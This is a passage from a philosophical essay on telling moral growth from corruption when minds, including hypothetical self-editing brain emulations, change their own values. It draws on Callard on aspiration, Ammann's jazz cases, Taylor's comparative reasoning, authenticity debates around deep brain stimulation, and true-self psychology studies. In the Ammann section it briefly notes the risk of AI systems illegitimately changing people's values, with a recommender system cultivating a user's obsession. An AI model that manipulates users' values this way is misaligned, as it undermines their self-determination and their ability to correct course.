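Callard thinks the dilemma leaves out people who partly grasp a value and are trying to grasp it better. She contrasts two changes in her own life. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she found that refusing their meat dishes conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest, so she gave up vegetarianism and tried to enjoy the food. She calls this self-cultivation, because a value she already held fully explains the change. When she began a doctorate in Classics, she had only a vague sense of what was good about a classicist's life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and went to Rome to speak Latin, and the value of that life slowly became clearer to her. She calls this aspiration.

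Aspirants, people trying to acquire a value they don't yet hold, act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. According to Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, these reasons rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect grasp" of a good, and the aspirant knows that her grasp is inadequate. Someone learning to love opera might promise herself a chocolate bar at the end, or pinch herself to stay awake. An opera lover needs neither, and the pinching makes sense only as a step towards listening without it.

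Callard escapes the dilemma by letting the later self set the standard. The aspirant is trying to live up to a future self she can't yet fully describe. Her own efforts lead to the new value, so it isn't an accident, even though it doesn't derive from her old values. Callard denies that this involves the future causing the past. The aspirant's present desires cause her efforts, and her later understanding determines whether they were good.

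*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that a proleptic reason really combines a reason the aspirant has, which isn't about the value she is pursuing, with a reason about that value, which she doesn't have. The chocolate would then explain why she goes to the opera, but nothing would explain why she goes for the sake of the music. A simpler account is that she is already slightly interested in opera and wants to pursue that interest. On either account, a mind can have some reason to pursue a value it doesn't fully hold, because people can appreciate things partially.

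The claims assessor doesn't fit this description. She knew she wanted her edit to help her work faster and sleep better, and she already valued both. An emulation would be aspiring if it dimly felt that strangers deserved more patience than it gave them, and set out to see why.

But an inkling can be wrong. A teenager may sense something admirable in a gangster's life, perhaps loyalty or fearlessness, and work hard to become the sort of person who appreciates it. Callard's *Self-Creation and Responsibility* holds that if such a life has no value, nobody can aspire to it, because people can't learn what isn't there. This makes aspiration a kind of growth by definition. A would-be gangster and a would-be classicist may feel equally drawn to their goals and work equally hard, so an observer can't tell which of them is aspiring without knowing which life is worth having. Callard explains how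 it can be reasonable to acquire a new value, but not how a mind can tell which of its inklings to trust.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann tries to assess how a value changed without first deciding whether the new value is good. Her *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* is about the risk that AI systems will change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes, but her main examples are three people who come to love jazz.

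A friend who loves jazz takes Daniel to a concert, and he falls asleep. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

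Most people would think Daniel's change was fine and Elsa's was not, even though both now love the same harmless thing. Ammann explains the difference by two criteria. One is self-determination, or how far the person directs the process herself. The other is the ability to correct course by slowing, stopping or redirecting the change. Daniel started the process because of his own inkling and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody coerced them, but they had no inkling to follow, the company that chose the videos wanted to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

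Ammann presents this as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education. These are hard cases for self-determination, since children don't direct their own upbringing, yet most people get their first values from it. Callard accepts that young children needn't understand what their schooling is for, because adults understand it on their behalf for a while. A defender of Ammann's criteria could say that a good upbringing leaves children increasingly able to correct course, whereas Elsa's cult tries to make its members less able to.

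The criteria also rule out some good changes. A reader of Ammann's work compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might have good reason to cross even though she couldn't change her mind in the middle. Ammann sees the appeal of this and concedes that her test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. An emulation that wanted to remove its own violent temper in one irreversible step would fully satisfy her first criterion but fail her second. Her caution is harder to defend in that case than for a button that changes billions of people without asking them.

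The assessor seems to meet both conditions, since she chose her edit and can load her saved copy whenever she likes. But cult members can be free to leave and still see no reason to. If the ability to correct course includes noticing reasons to do so, the assessor may have lost that ability along with her guilt. Ammann's test can't settle her case until someone finds out whether she has.

A change can also satisfy both criteria and still be corrupt, because the criteria apply only to how the change happened. A man who suspected there was something admirable about cruelty could come to love cruel speeches in the same way that Daniel came to love jazz.

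### Explaining the earlier mistake

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1992), the philosopher Charles Taylor suggests a way to compare an old view with a new one when they share no standard for judging them. The change is a gain if the new view can explain what went wrong with the old one, and the old view can't do the same for the new one. Taylor borrows the idea from Alasdair MacIntyre's work on the history of science.

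His main example is Galileo. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain what kept a cannonball going after it left the cannon, and looked in vain for something in the air that might be pushing it. According to later theories of inertia, a moving object keeps moving unless something stops it, so nothing needs to push the cannonball. Someone who accepts inertia can explain both the cannonball's motion and why it puzzled the Aristotelians, but an Aristotelian has no comparable account of why Galileo's successors did so well.

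Taylor thinks that people can improve morally in a similar way. He describes Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete eventually realises that he had been assuming that his family owed him more because he was the eldest. He had never put this into words, and once he does, he can't accept it. Pete is confident that he has grown because he knows that he changed by giving up a confused belief, which he could hold only while he didn't recognise it.

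This test compares Pete's new view with his old one, so it doesn't require proof that his new values are correct. Taylor claims only that the new view is better than the old one, and a third view might be better still. Such a comparison suits a self-editing mind, which often has to choose between two versions of itself and has no list of correct values to check them against.

However, converts can often explain their earlier doubts too. Suppose Elsa's cult teaches that people who find jazz boring have closed souls. Elsa can now explain why she used to yawn at jazz concerts. She can also dismiss her sister's objections by saying that her sister has a closed soul. If explaining past errors were enough to show growth, Elsa's change would count as growth just as much as Pete's.

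Taylor's test also requires that the old view be unable to explain the new one, but the old Elsa could explain the new Elsa by pointing to the drugs and the pressure. The new Elsa will reply that this is just what a closed soul would think, but she could say that about any objection. Pete's explanation could have turned out wrong, for example if he had been just as angry whenever his parents gave him special privileges. It also concerned a problem he already had, since he was miserable before anyone offered him a theory about it. The Aristotelians likewise knew that cannonballs were a problem. Elsa had no such problem, because she was content to be bored by jazz.

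A more skilful cult would choose members who did have difficulties. It might tell a lonely man that selfishness has kept him apart from other people. He joins, makes friends and stops being lonely, so the doctrine seems to explain his old life. His brother thinks any group that met three times a week would have had the same effect. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to look at lonely people who joined a choir instead. The convert may not be the best person to assess the results, because the cult has also influenced what he thinks of his brother.

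The assessor's case needs outside evidence too. She now attributes her sleepless nights to exhaustion, but her old self would have attributed her later calm to a loss of moral perception. Each view can explain the other, so Taylor's test can't settle which is right by itself. The audit of her old refusals could help settle it by showing how often her guilt had been justified.

Self-editing also makes Taylor's third and most direct kind of argument less reliable. He imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He rubs his eyes, looks carefully, and still sees it. He trusts the second look, however unlikely the elephant, because he knows from experience that looking carefully reduces error. Pete trusts his change of heart for a similar reason. But an emulation could edit itself to feel that it had just cleared up a confusion it never had. This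 would feel the same as clearing up a real confusion, so the emulation would need to check a log to find out whether it had been confused.

### Installing the finished value

If someone sold a finished love of music as an edit, an emulation could install it instantly without going to any concerts, but that would not be aspiration. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* describes Callard as rejecting the idea that a person makes one decision to be changed and the rest happens by itself. In Callard's account, aspirants do the work of acquiring the value themselves, from beginning to end.

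Callard contrasts the aspirant with a patient, who can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor because she already knows that she wants to be cured. An aspirant can't be sure that she wants the new value until she has it, so part of aspiring is finding out whether she does, which teachers and friends can help with but can't do for her.

This might seem to be only a point about risk. Going slowly gives the aspirant many chances to discover that her inkling was wrong, and someone certain that the edit was good could skip those chances.

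Going slowly also helps a mind decide what to aim at. Callard's career as a classicist was, in her words, "brief and doomed", and she became a philosopher. If she could have installed a finished love of Classics at twenty-two, she would have been content with it and might never have left. Callard says many undergraduates have even less idea where they are going, since they often arrive at university without having heard of the subject they will come to love. Somebody has to specify a value before anyone can install it, and a beginner doesn't know enough to do so. Someone who had already done the work would have to specify it, or a company with its own idea of what customers should love.

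A further problem comes from what it means to value something. Callard adopts Samuel Scheffler's account, on which valuing music has four parts: believing that music is good, responding to it emotionally, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. An edit that left out the last part would produce something more like a craving, which the emulation might wish it didn't have. Including that part would install approval along with the value, so on this account every complete installation of a value is self-validating. An aspirant also ends up feeling that her love of music is warranted, but that feeling develops as she listens, and it might not have developed if the music had been poor.

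An emulation could avoid much of this by letting a copy do the listening. If the copy started from the same file, spent two subjective years going to concerts and came to love them, the original could take on the result, as the engineer did earlier with a copy's year of reflection. The original would lose little except its claim to have done the work itself. But the copy would still have to go slowly, so the method saves the original's time without removing the need for aspiration. It would save little time for anyone else, because at a thousand times human speed, two years of concerts would take less than eighteen hours.

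Editing might be more useful for supporting aspiration than for replacing it. A newcomer to opera may drink coffee beforehand, and an emulation could make itself less prone to boredom for a month while it learned to listen. It would still have to find out for itself whether the music was worth loving. But boredom is also one way listeners find out that a piece isn't very good.

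## Does authenticity show which changes are the mind's own?

An emulation that installed a love of music might wonder afterwards whether the love was really its own. Authenticity, or being true to oneself, seems to help tell growth from corruption if growth makes people more fully themselves and corruption turns them into somebody else. To use it this way, we have to know which self people should be true to, and philosophers have argued about that since the 1990s, when Prozac became popular.

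### Prozac and the accountant

In *Listening to Prozac*, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described shy, tentative patients who became confident and decisive on the drug. Some asked to stay on it after their original symptoms had gone. Erler (2013) points out in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* that it is hard to tell whether Prozac enhanced these patients or treated them, since some may have been mildly depressed for most of their lives.

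The bioethicist Carl Elliott worried that such drugs could lead people away from their true selves. Bolt (2007), in *True to Oneself?*, discusses Elliott's example of an accountant in Illinois who looks at his lawn mower and suburban house and wonders whether this is all there is. Prozac might cheer him up, but if his life really is empty, he may be better off knowing it. Elliott traces the worry to the idea that each person has a unique way of living that she has to look inward to find. On this view, Prozac might give her a better personality that isn't her own. Erler notes that Elliott is ambivalent about this worry.

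David DeGrazia, a philosopher who defends enhancement, thinks its critics confuse two kinds of identity. The critics argue that enhancement alters a person's identity, and that altering someone's identity is highly problematic. The first claim is true of narrative identity, which consists of the traits, values and history a person would mention if asked who she was. The second is plausible for numerical identity, which means being the same individual over time. A drug that changed numerical identity would replace the patient with someone else, but Prozac doesn't do this.

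Bolt replies that changes in narrative identity also matter a great deal. She describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose doctors spent a year adjusting his brain stimulator. At some settings he was tireless and impulsive, and at others intensely happy. He was plainly still the same individual, but his family and friends no longer recognised him as the person he had been, and he lost some of those friends.

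In DeGrazia's view, people may create themselves, and a project of self-creation is authentic if it is autonomous and honest. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, identifies with that preference, and doesn't identify with it mainly because of influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. A woman who wants surgery to look like a Barbie doll fails this test if she doesn't realise how sexist norms have shaped her wish. She may pass if she knows this and has seriously considered the alternatives.

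But a change may also affect the person's reflection on it. DeGrazia imagines a man, Chiang, whose party has brainwashed him into burning books and torturing intellectuals. Chiang understands what the party did and is sincerely grateful. DeGrazia thinks the changed man's reflection is the one that counts, so he accepts that Chiang's desire to burn books is now autonomous. On this view, authenticity depends on the kind of approval that a self-validating change can produce.

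### Neither a fixed core nor a free choice

Elliott's worry fits an older view, associated with Rousseau and the Romantics, that people have a stable inner self they should discover and live by. DeGrazia's defence is closer to the view of existentialists such as Sartre, who denied that people have an essence and held that they make themselves through their choices. Most philosophers in the enhancement debate now reject the extreme forms of both views.

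There is little reason to believe in an inner core that upbringing, illness and other people leave untouched, and even if there were one, it would be hard to identify. A woman who has been shy since she was four may have a shy nature, or she may have learned that speaking up got her into trouble. But people don't create themselves from nothing either. They make choices using talents, memories and dispositions they didn't choose, many of which are hard to change. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, therefore follow Levy in combining self-discovery with self-creation. People have some fairly stable traits, and they can choose which to develop and which to play down.

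An emulation's original brain scan records what a person was like on one day, after decades of outside influence. A scan made twenty years earlier would have recorded someone different, so the scan doesn't give the emulation a fixed self. An emulation could change dispositions that a biological person is stuck with, which gives it more room for self-creation, but it would still have to choose its first edit using the values it was copied with.

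If the true self can change, we need a way to tell authentic changes from inauthentic ones. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of condition. Some require a change to cohere with the rest of the person, some require her to endorse it, and some concern her relations with other people.

### An emulation deletes its jealousy

Suppose an emulation called Martin has been jealous since his teens. He reads his wife's messages and sulks when she mentions a colleague. He has always believed that people should trust those they love, and he is ashamed after every scene, but he has never done anything about his jealousy. One night his wife tells him that she will leave if it happens again. By morning he has decided, without reservation, to delete his capacity for jealousy. He saves a copy of himself and then makes the edit.

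Harry Frankfurt's later work combines endorsement with coherence. He thought that people torn between desires become authentic by wholeheartedly taking one side, and that such decisions help make them who they are. By this standard, Martin's edit is authentic. But if Martin had still half believed that jealousy proves love, the edit might have ended the conflict by removing one side of it, which is different from making a decision, even though he would have felt just as undivided afterwards.

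Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that accounts like those of Frankfurt and DeGrazia give no guidance to people trying to decide. If Martin is unsure whether his jealous self or his trusting self is the real one, it doesn't help to tell him that the real one is whichever he wholeheartedly chooses.

Pugh and colleagues try to answer this objection by appealing to lasting values. They think the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, which tend to last because the person has reasons for them. Even a radical change can be authentic if she can make sense of it using values she already held. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts change the miser Scrooge by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already wanted to avoid. Pugh and colleagues compare this kind of change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors can replace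 any plank but have to stand on the others as they work.

Martin's edit passes this test easily, because he has long valued trust. It doesn't matter that the edit acted directly on his mind. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a patient who consents to brain stimulation because she wants to stop valuing a very low weight. If the stimulation works, the change makes sense to her in light of that earlier wish, even if she doesn't understand how the electrodes produced it.

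They also treat changes in traits as less serious than changes in values. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease developed strong sexual urges under stimulation, which dismayed him and were alien to him. He could still use his own values to judge whether the treatment was worth it. Stimulation that made a patient apathetic would be more troubling, because he might stop caring about the apathy. Likewise, if Martin has lost only the pangs of jealousy, he can still judge what he has done. If he has also stopped caring whether his wife is faithful, his approval of the edit counts for less.

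Erler sets a stricter condition, based on the story of a person's life. He thinks someone tempted to change a central part of that story should do so only if the change grows out of a commitment already in it. His best-known example, retold in *Memory-Modulation*, concerns Elisabeth and Sonya, whose classmates bullied them at school. Years later the bullies invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. She also wishes she could be like Sonya, so she takes propranolol, a drug that dulls the emotional force of her memories. She now treats the bullies as if she had forgiven them, though none of them has apologised. Whether this change meets Erler's condition depends largely on whether her wish to be like Sonya was a real commitment or just a longing for relief.

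Martin is in a similar position. He disapproved of his jealousy for years but did nothing about it until he was about to lose his wife, so it is doubtful whether he was committed to changing. If he had spent those years in therapy and then used the edit to remove what was left of the jealousy, Erler's condition would clearly allow it. It would be worse if Martin had also deleted his memories of the scenes he made, because he might not know why his wife still hides her phone. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, warns that such deletions can leave gaps in people's understanding of how they came to be where they are.

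In *Assessing Enhancement Technologies*, Iftode (2019) writes that people find out who they are partly by experiment. He borrows Nietzsche's idea of "brief habits", ways of living that someone takes up with passion and later drops. On his view, whatever a person chooses to return to after trying alternatives is authentically theirs. He therefore favours reversible techniques, such as drugs people can stop taking and stimulators they can turn off. He doubts that coherence always matters most, since people sometimes need to break with their past.

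By Iftode's standard, it is too early to say whether Martin's edit was authentic. Martin should live for a while without jealousy, then with it again, and see which condition he returns to. His saved copy makes this possible, but without jealousy he may see no reason to restore it. He could agree in advance to alternate several times and keep his memories throughout. Even then, like Ruth with her stimulator, he would have no neutral state from which to make the final choice.

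Some conditions for authenticity concern pressure from other people. Bolt favours Insoo Hyun's proposal that people's values are inauthentic if others have denied them reasonable alternatives for morally illegitimate reasons. Martin's wife put pressure on him, but she was entitled to leave. If his employer had threatened to delete any emulation that refused the edit, the values he gained from it would be inauthentic on this proposal. Other people can also help someone become authentic. Iftode borrows Bernard Williams's idea that people's attitudes shift constantly until others start to rely on them, and he gives particular weight to the opinions of critical friends. In *I Am Who I Am*, Baylis (2011) argues that identities are always changing through such relationships, so she sees brain stimulation as a threat only when it undermines a person's agency.

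The verdicts change if we alter Martin's history:

| Condition | Martin as described | He admired jealousy until last night | Ten years of therapy, but still torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wholehearted decision | Authentic | Authentic | Not authentic |
| Fit with lasting values | Authentic | Authentic if another lasting value, such as his marriage, explains the change | Unclear until he decides which he values more, trust or possessive love |
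| Growth from an earlier commitment | Doubtful | Not authentic | Authentic |
| Return after trying both | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| No illegitimate pressure | Authentic | Authentic | Authentic |

The middle column shows how lenient the test of lasting values can be. Someone who chooses to edit himself almost always has an existing value that explains the choice. Even the claims assessor's edit passes, since she valued her job and her sleep. Pugh and colleagues also accept that people may eventually replace all their values this way, one at a time, so her twenty small steps to zero guilt could pass too.

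### A more wholehearted bully

An authentic change can also be corrupting. Suppose an emulation works as a foreman and enjoys humiliating the people under him. Now and then he feels pity and lets someone off. He has always despised his pity as weakness, so he deletes his capacity for it.

He is now wholehearted, and his values fit together better than before. The edit grew out of a lifelong contempt for softness, and nobody pressured him into it. He could restore his pity for a month, hate it, and go back to being cruel, as many times as Iftode might require. The edit therefore meets all of these conditions, yet it has made him worse.

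Removing his pity has also made the foreman harder to improve. Scrooge changed because the ghosts found something in him to appeal to, and the foreman's pity might have served the same purpose. A mind that removes its inconsistencies to be more authentic may lose the parts that could have corrected it.

We could avoid this result by saying that only good commitments are authentic. Discussing a suicide bomber, Iftode quotes Charles Guignon's remark that our reluctance to call such a person authentic suggests that the content of a commitment matters as well as its intensity. But then we would have to know the foreman's values were bad before calling them inauthentic, so authenticity couldn't help us find out whether they were bad.

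Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill make a related suggestion for patients with two conflicting sets of values. If people widely regard only one set as reasonable, they think this is some reason to see it as the patient's true self. Pugh and colleagues admit that their account can't easily choose between two sets of values that are each coherent, which is also a problem for an emulation comparing its edited and unedited copies. But they object to Nyholm and O'Neill's test because authenticity is supposed to protect individuality, and because doctors could use the test to pass off their own view of what is good for patients as the patients' own. The test could also give the wrong answer where popular opinion is bad. In a society that took slavery for granted, a slave-owner's doubts about it might have seemed foreign to his true self.

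Pugh and colleagues think authenticity matters mainly for the person whose life it is. They cite Mill's view that a person's own way of living is best for him because it is his own. This supports letting Martin decide about his jealousy, but the foreman's workers have little reason to care how authentic the foreman is.

### What patients say about becoming themselves

People who receive deep brain stimulation often have to ask which changes are their own. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received it for severe OCD. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as people, and one felt less herself. One woman said that the compulsions used to come first, with her somewhere behind them, and that now she was in front.

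Whether patients saw a change as their own didn't depend only on whether they liked it. A woman the researchers call Janet became more assertive and less interested in other people, and she lost several friends. She disliked some of this, but on the whole she thought it was who she really was and that OCD had made her too accommodating. Another woman's sex drive rose so sharply that she felt "as if there was someone standing next to me" who had the desire. Her therapist adjusted the settings, and she felt like herself again.

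Half of the patients judged the changes by comparing themselves with how they had been before the illness. Some asked relatives who remembered them from that time, and one noticed that he had started doing things his father used to do. Martin couldn't compare himself with an earlier self, because he has been jealous all his adult life.

Some patients found it difficult too. Adrian developed OCD at 13 and lived with it for more than four decades. Stimulation removed about 95 per cent of his compulsions, and he believes he has become the man he would have been without them. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but she told the researchers, "This is not the man I married". She says he talks to strangers in shops and doesn't notice when he is annoying people. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came straight back. De Haan and colleagues point out that relatives' opinions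 can't settle such cases, because a partner may never have known the patient without the illness.

These interviews are limited evidence about changes in values. Patients mostly described changes in how they behaved and expressed themselves, while their convictions and moral outlook stayed the same. They also received cognitive behavioural therapy as part of the treatment, so it is hard to tell which changes came from the electrodes.

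Patients may also fail to notice how they have changed. Mania can distort their judgement, as it did for the Parkinson's patient who chose the psychiatric ward, but the problem isn't limited to mania. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease in which relatives thought the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients saw no such change. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (2023), patients and carers rated the patients' personalities similarly before surgery, but afterwards carers reported more apathy and disinhibition than the patients did. The patients may have lost some insight into themselves, or their carers may have found the changes harder to live with.

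### How often does it happen?

Researchers disagree about how common these changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that the ethical debate had become a bubble, because philosophers were publishing more and more about how stimulation might alter personality, identity and authenticity, but few studies of patients supported their claims. In their 2020 reply to critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, they warned that unfounded fears could lead people to refuse a useful treatment. They still considered personality change a critical ethical concern and called for better ways of measuring it.

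Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that concern about stimulation changing personality was exaggerated but not unfounded. They took de Haan's interviews to show that stimulation can affect authenticity differently even in patients with the same disorder. Evidence was still scarce several years later. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 77 works, of which 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two reported quantitative data.

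Newer studies of Parkinson's disease have produced different results. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) followed 49 patients and their care partners, who rated the characteristics each patient most feared losing. On average, those characteristics became *more* evident after stimulation. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 patients with stimulators reported becoming less extraverted, and 11 reported becoming more neurotic. But they had to remember what they had been like before treatment, which for most was several years earlier, and the disease may have changed them since then.

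Better measurements of personality would not settle whether the changes were authentic. Pugh (2020) points out in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that none of the main theories of authenticity implies that a change is inauthentic just because it alters someone's personality. A man who had forced himself to be sociable for years might score as less extraverted after treatment and feel more like himself.

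## Do people call a change growth only because they like the result?

Most of the OCD patients interviewed about their brain stimulation said they had become more themselves. They may have recognised something about who they were, or they may simply have liked the result. Psychologists have studied such judgements, mostly by describing someone who has changed and asking participants whether the change came from that person's "true self".

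The philosopher Joshua Knobe discussed Mark Pierpont, a follower of the "ex-gay" movement who was torn between his attraction to men and his belief that he should resist it. In remarks published in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe says people will disagree about which side is the real Pierpont, depending on whether they think a gay life is valuable. Noah Millman replied that Pierpont himself would probably say the real him was the one in conflict.

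### Strangers who changed

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 130 people read short descriptions of strangers who had changed. Some changes were morally good, such as a deadbeat father becoming a loving one, and others were bad or neutral. For each change, the readers chose whether it came from the stranger's true self, meaning the deepest part of his being, or from a surface self made up of things he had learned from society. They chose the true self more often for good changes than for bad ones.

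In the second experiment, 201 people judged changes that liberals and conservatives view differently. Each group was more likely to see the true self in changes that fitted its own values, but the effect was small.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants credited 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four bad ones. One of the largest differences was for alcoholism. When a stranger stopped being an alcoholic, 267 participants said the change came from his true self and 133 said it came from his surface self. When a stranger became an alcoholic, 139 chose the true self and 238 the surface self.

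The political effect was much larger than in the original. On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, it was 0.35 instead of 0.04. Readers rated on a nine-point scale how far each change came from a true self that had been there all along:

| Readers | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

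Conservatives still rated the liberal changes above the midpoint, perhaps because these included a sexist becoming egalitarian and a greedy person becoming generous. The conservative changes included an atheist becoming religious.

Approval doesn't explain all of these answers. If readers had simply credited the true self with whatever they liked, neutral changes should have scored between the good and bad ones. But readers credited the true self with only 1.46 of the four neutral changes on average, fewer than the bad ones. Perhaps a switch from a PC to a Mac seems too trivial to come from the deepest self. Some of the patients' own reports don't fit either. Janet, for example, disliked parts of her new assertiveness but still thought it was who she really was.

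The third experiment compared feelings with beliefs. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that which of the two people assigned to the true self depended on which one they thought was good. One exception was a man who believed that same-sex relationships were acceptable but felt disgusted by them. Many people said that both the belief and the disgust belonged to his true self, which is much how Millman saw Pierpont.

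### Why moral changes seem to matter most

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which traits people consider essential to someone's identity. Moral traits ranked as the most essential. Memory, especially of emotional events and a person's own life, was fairly important, and basic perception was among the least important. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

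These were judgements about imaginary cases, so Strohminger and Nichols turned to real ones in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They studied relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's mainly damages memory, and ALS mainly affects movement, which made it a useful comparison. The researchers recruited 248 family members, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in identity. Across the three diseases, moral damage was the main reason patients seemed like different people, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

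This is better evidence than stories about strangers, because the relatives had watched someone they knew change. But all three diseases cause damage, so the study can't show how families would react to someone who became morally better.

Moral improvement may also disrupt a person's perceived identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* summarises research in which both good and bad moral changes did so more than memory loss did. It also reports that people with higher psychopathy scores within the normal range give moral traits less weight when they judge identity, and sometimes no more weight than other traits.

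### A kinder Phineas Gage

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of the railway worker Phineas Gage. He survived, but some who knew him reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often use the story to suggest that a large enough change in character can seem to replace one person with another.

In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) wondered whether people see Gage as a different person partly because he was said to have become worse. He gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind Phineas became cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel Phineas became kind. The two changes were equally large. Participants then rated whether he was still the same person, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that he was) to 7 (strongly agree that the original Phineas no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel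 and 2.61 when he became kind.

Tobia ran a second experiment, also with 140 people, on Parfit's Russian nobleman. Half read the original case, in which a young socialist fears losing his ideals. The other half read a reversed case, in which a young opponent of socialism fears that he will one day want to give his land to the peasants. Participants were more willing to say that the older man was a different person, and so could not release his wife from her promise, when he had lost his socialist ideals (3.63) than when he had gained them (2.85).

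These differences are modest, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale. Still, whether someone has improved is a separate question from whether he is the same person, and people's answers to one seem to affect their answers to the other. In a follow-up, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports that the direction of a change also affects people's judgements about ethical questions in neuroscience.

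### A pill that lets the real self out

People also use ideas about the true self when deciding whether to change themselves. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people in four studies whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports that they ranked kindness and empathy as the most fundamental, and reflexes and rote memory as the least. Participants mentioned authenticity most often as a concern.

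This shows that people are warier of changing some traits than others. As Philosophy, et cetera (2009) pointed out, it does not show that few people want more empathy.

When advertisements said that a drug would *enable* the fundamental self rather than enhance it, people became more interested in drugs for fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. Before her edit, the claims assessor might have hesitated to alter her guilt, because it is so close to kindness. A company could have overcome her hesitation by promising that the same edit would free the confident woman underneath.

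### Misanthropes, Tibetans and rock bands

Most of these participants were American, so belief in a good true self might be particular to Americans. In *Consistent belief in a good true self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues (2017) compared people in the United States with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where the researchers expected identity to depend more on relationships. The tendency to see the true self as good was similar in all four countries. It also appeared in misanthropes.

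Some contributors to the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club* were unconvinced. One wrote that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to be worth discussing. In *Nina Strohminger’s response*, she defends the finding as robust across the cultures studied but doesn't claim that it is universal. Evidence from four countries can't establish that it is universal, but it makes the result harder to attribute to American optimism.

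Buddhist Tibetans, who explicitly deny that there is a self, give similar answers. In research cited by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, they considered moral traits more central to a person's essence than any other psychological trait.

According to the same review, participants also judge that nations, rock bands, universities and academic conferences keep more of their identity when they improve than when they deteriorate. Hardly anyone has a personal stake in believing that conferences are good deep down, so wishful thinking about human nature probably isn't the whole explanation. People may tend to think that things in general have essences and that those essences are good.

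### The argument that the true self is a fiction

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self can't be a scientific concept, for two reasons. What people include in someone's true self depends on their own values. People also keep believing in it despite almost any evidence, since they assume that even miserable and dishonest people are good deep down. The researchers say belief in a true self may be useful, but call the true self "a fiction nonetheless".

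If people call a change growth only because they like the result, someone who says "I became more myself" may mean "I approve of what I became". Her remark sounds like a separate reason to trust the change, but it would only restate her approval.

Even so, the experiments don't rule out that some changes are improvements. They measured people's judgments about where changes came from and whether someone was still the same person. An alcoholic who stops drinking may be better off even if he has no true self that wanted to stop.

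A realist, who thinks that some changes really are better than others, can make a stronger reply. People's judgements depend on their values, but they can still be about something real. Two doctors trained in different theories may disagree about whether a patient is recovering, but there is still a fact about whether he is. Similarly, when liberals and conservatives disagree about a stranger's conversion, one side may be seeing it more clearly. Tobia leaves room for a similar reply about identity. If the direction of a change doesn't affect whether someone remains the same person, his results are a reason to distrust people's intuitions, but if it does, people may be noticing something that philosophers had missed.

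Some improvements may also draw on something already in the person. A drinker may have wanted to stop for years, and Scrooge was already afraid of dying alone. An emulation could look for such evidence in its old files and diaries. Participants in the experiments had no such records, so they had to guess, and they guessed more generously when they liked the result. The same search could also show that a bad change had earlier roots, as with the foreman who deleted his pity after despising it all his life.

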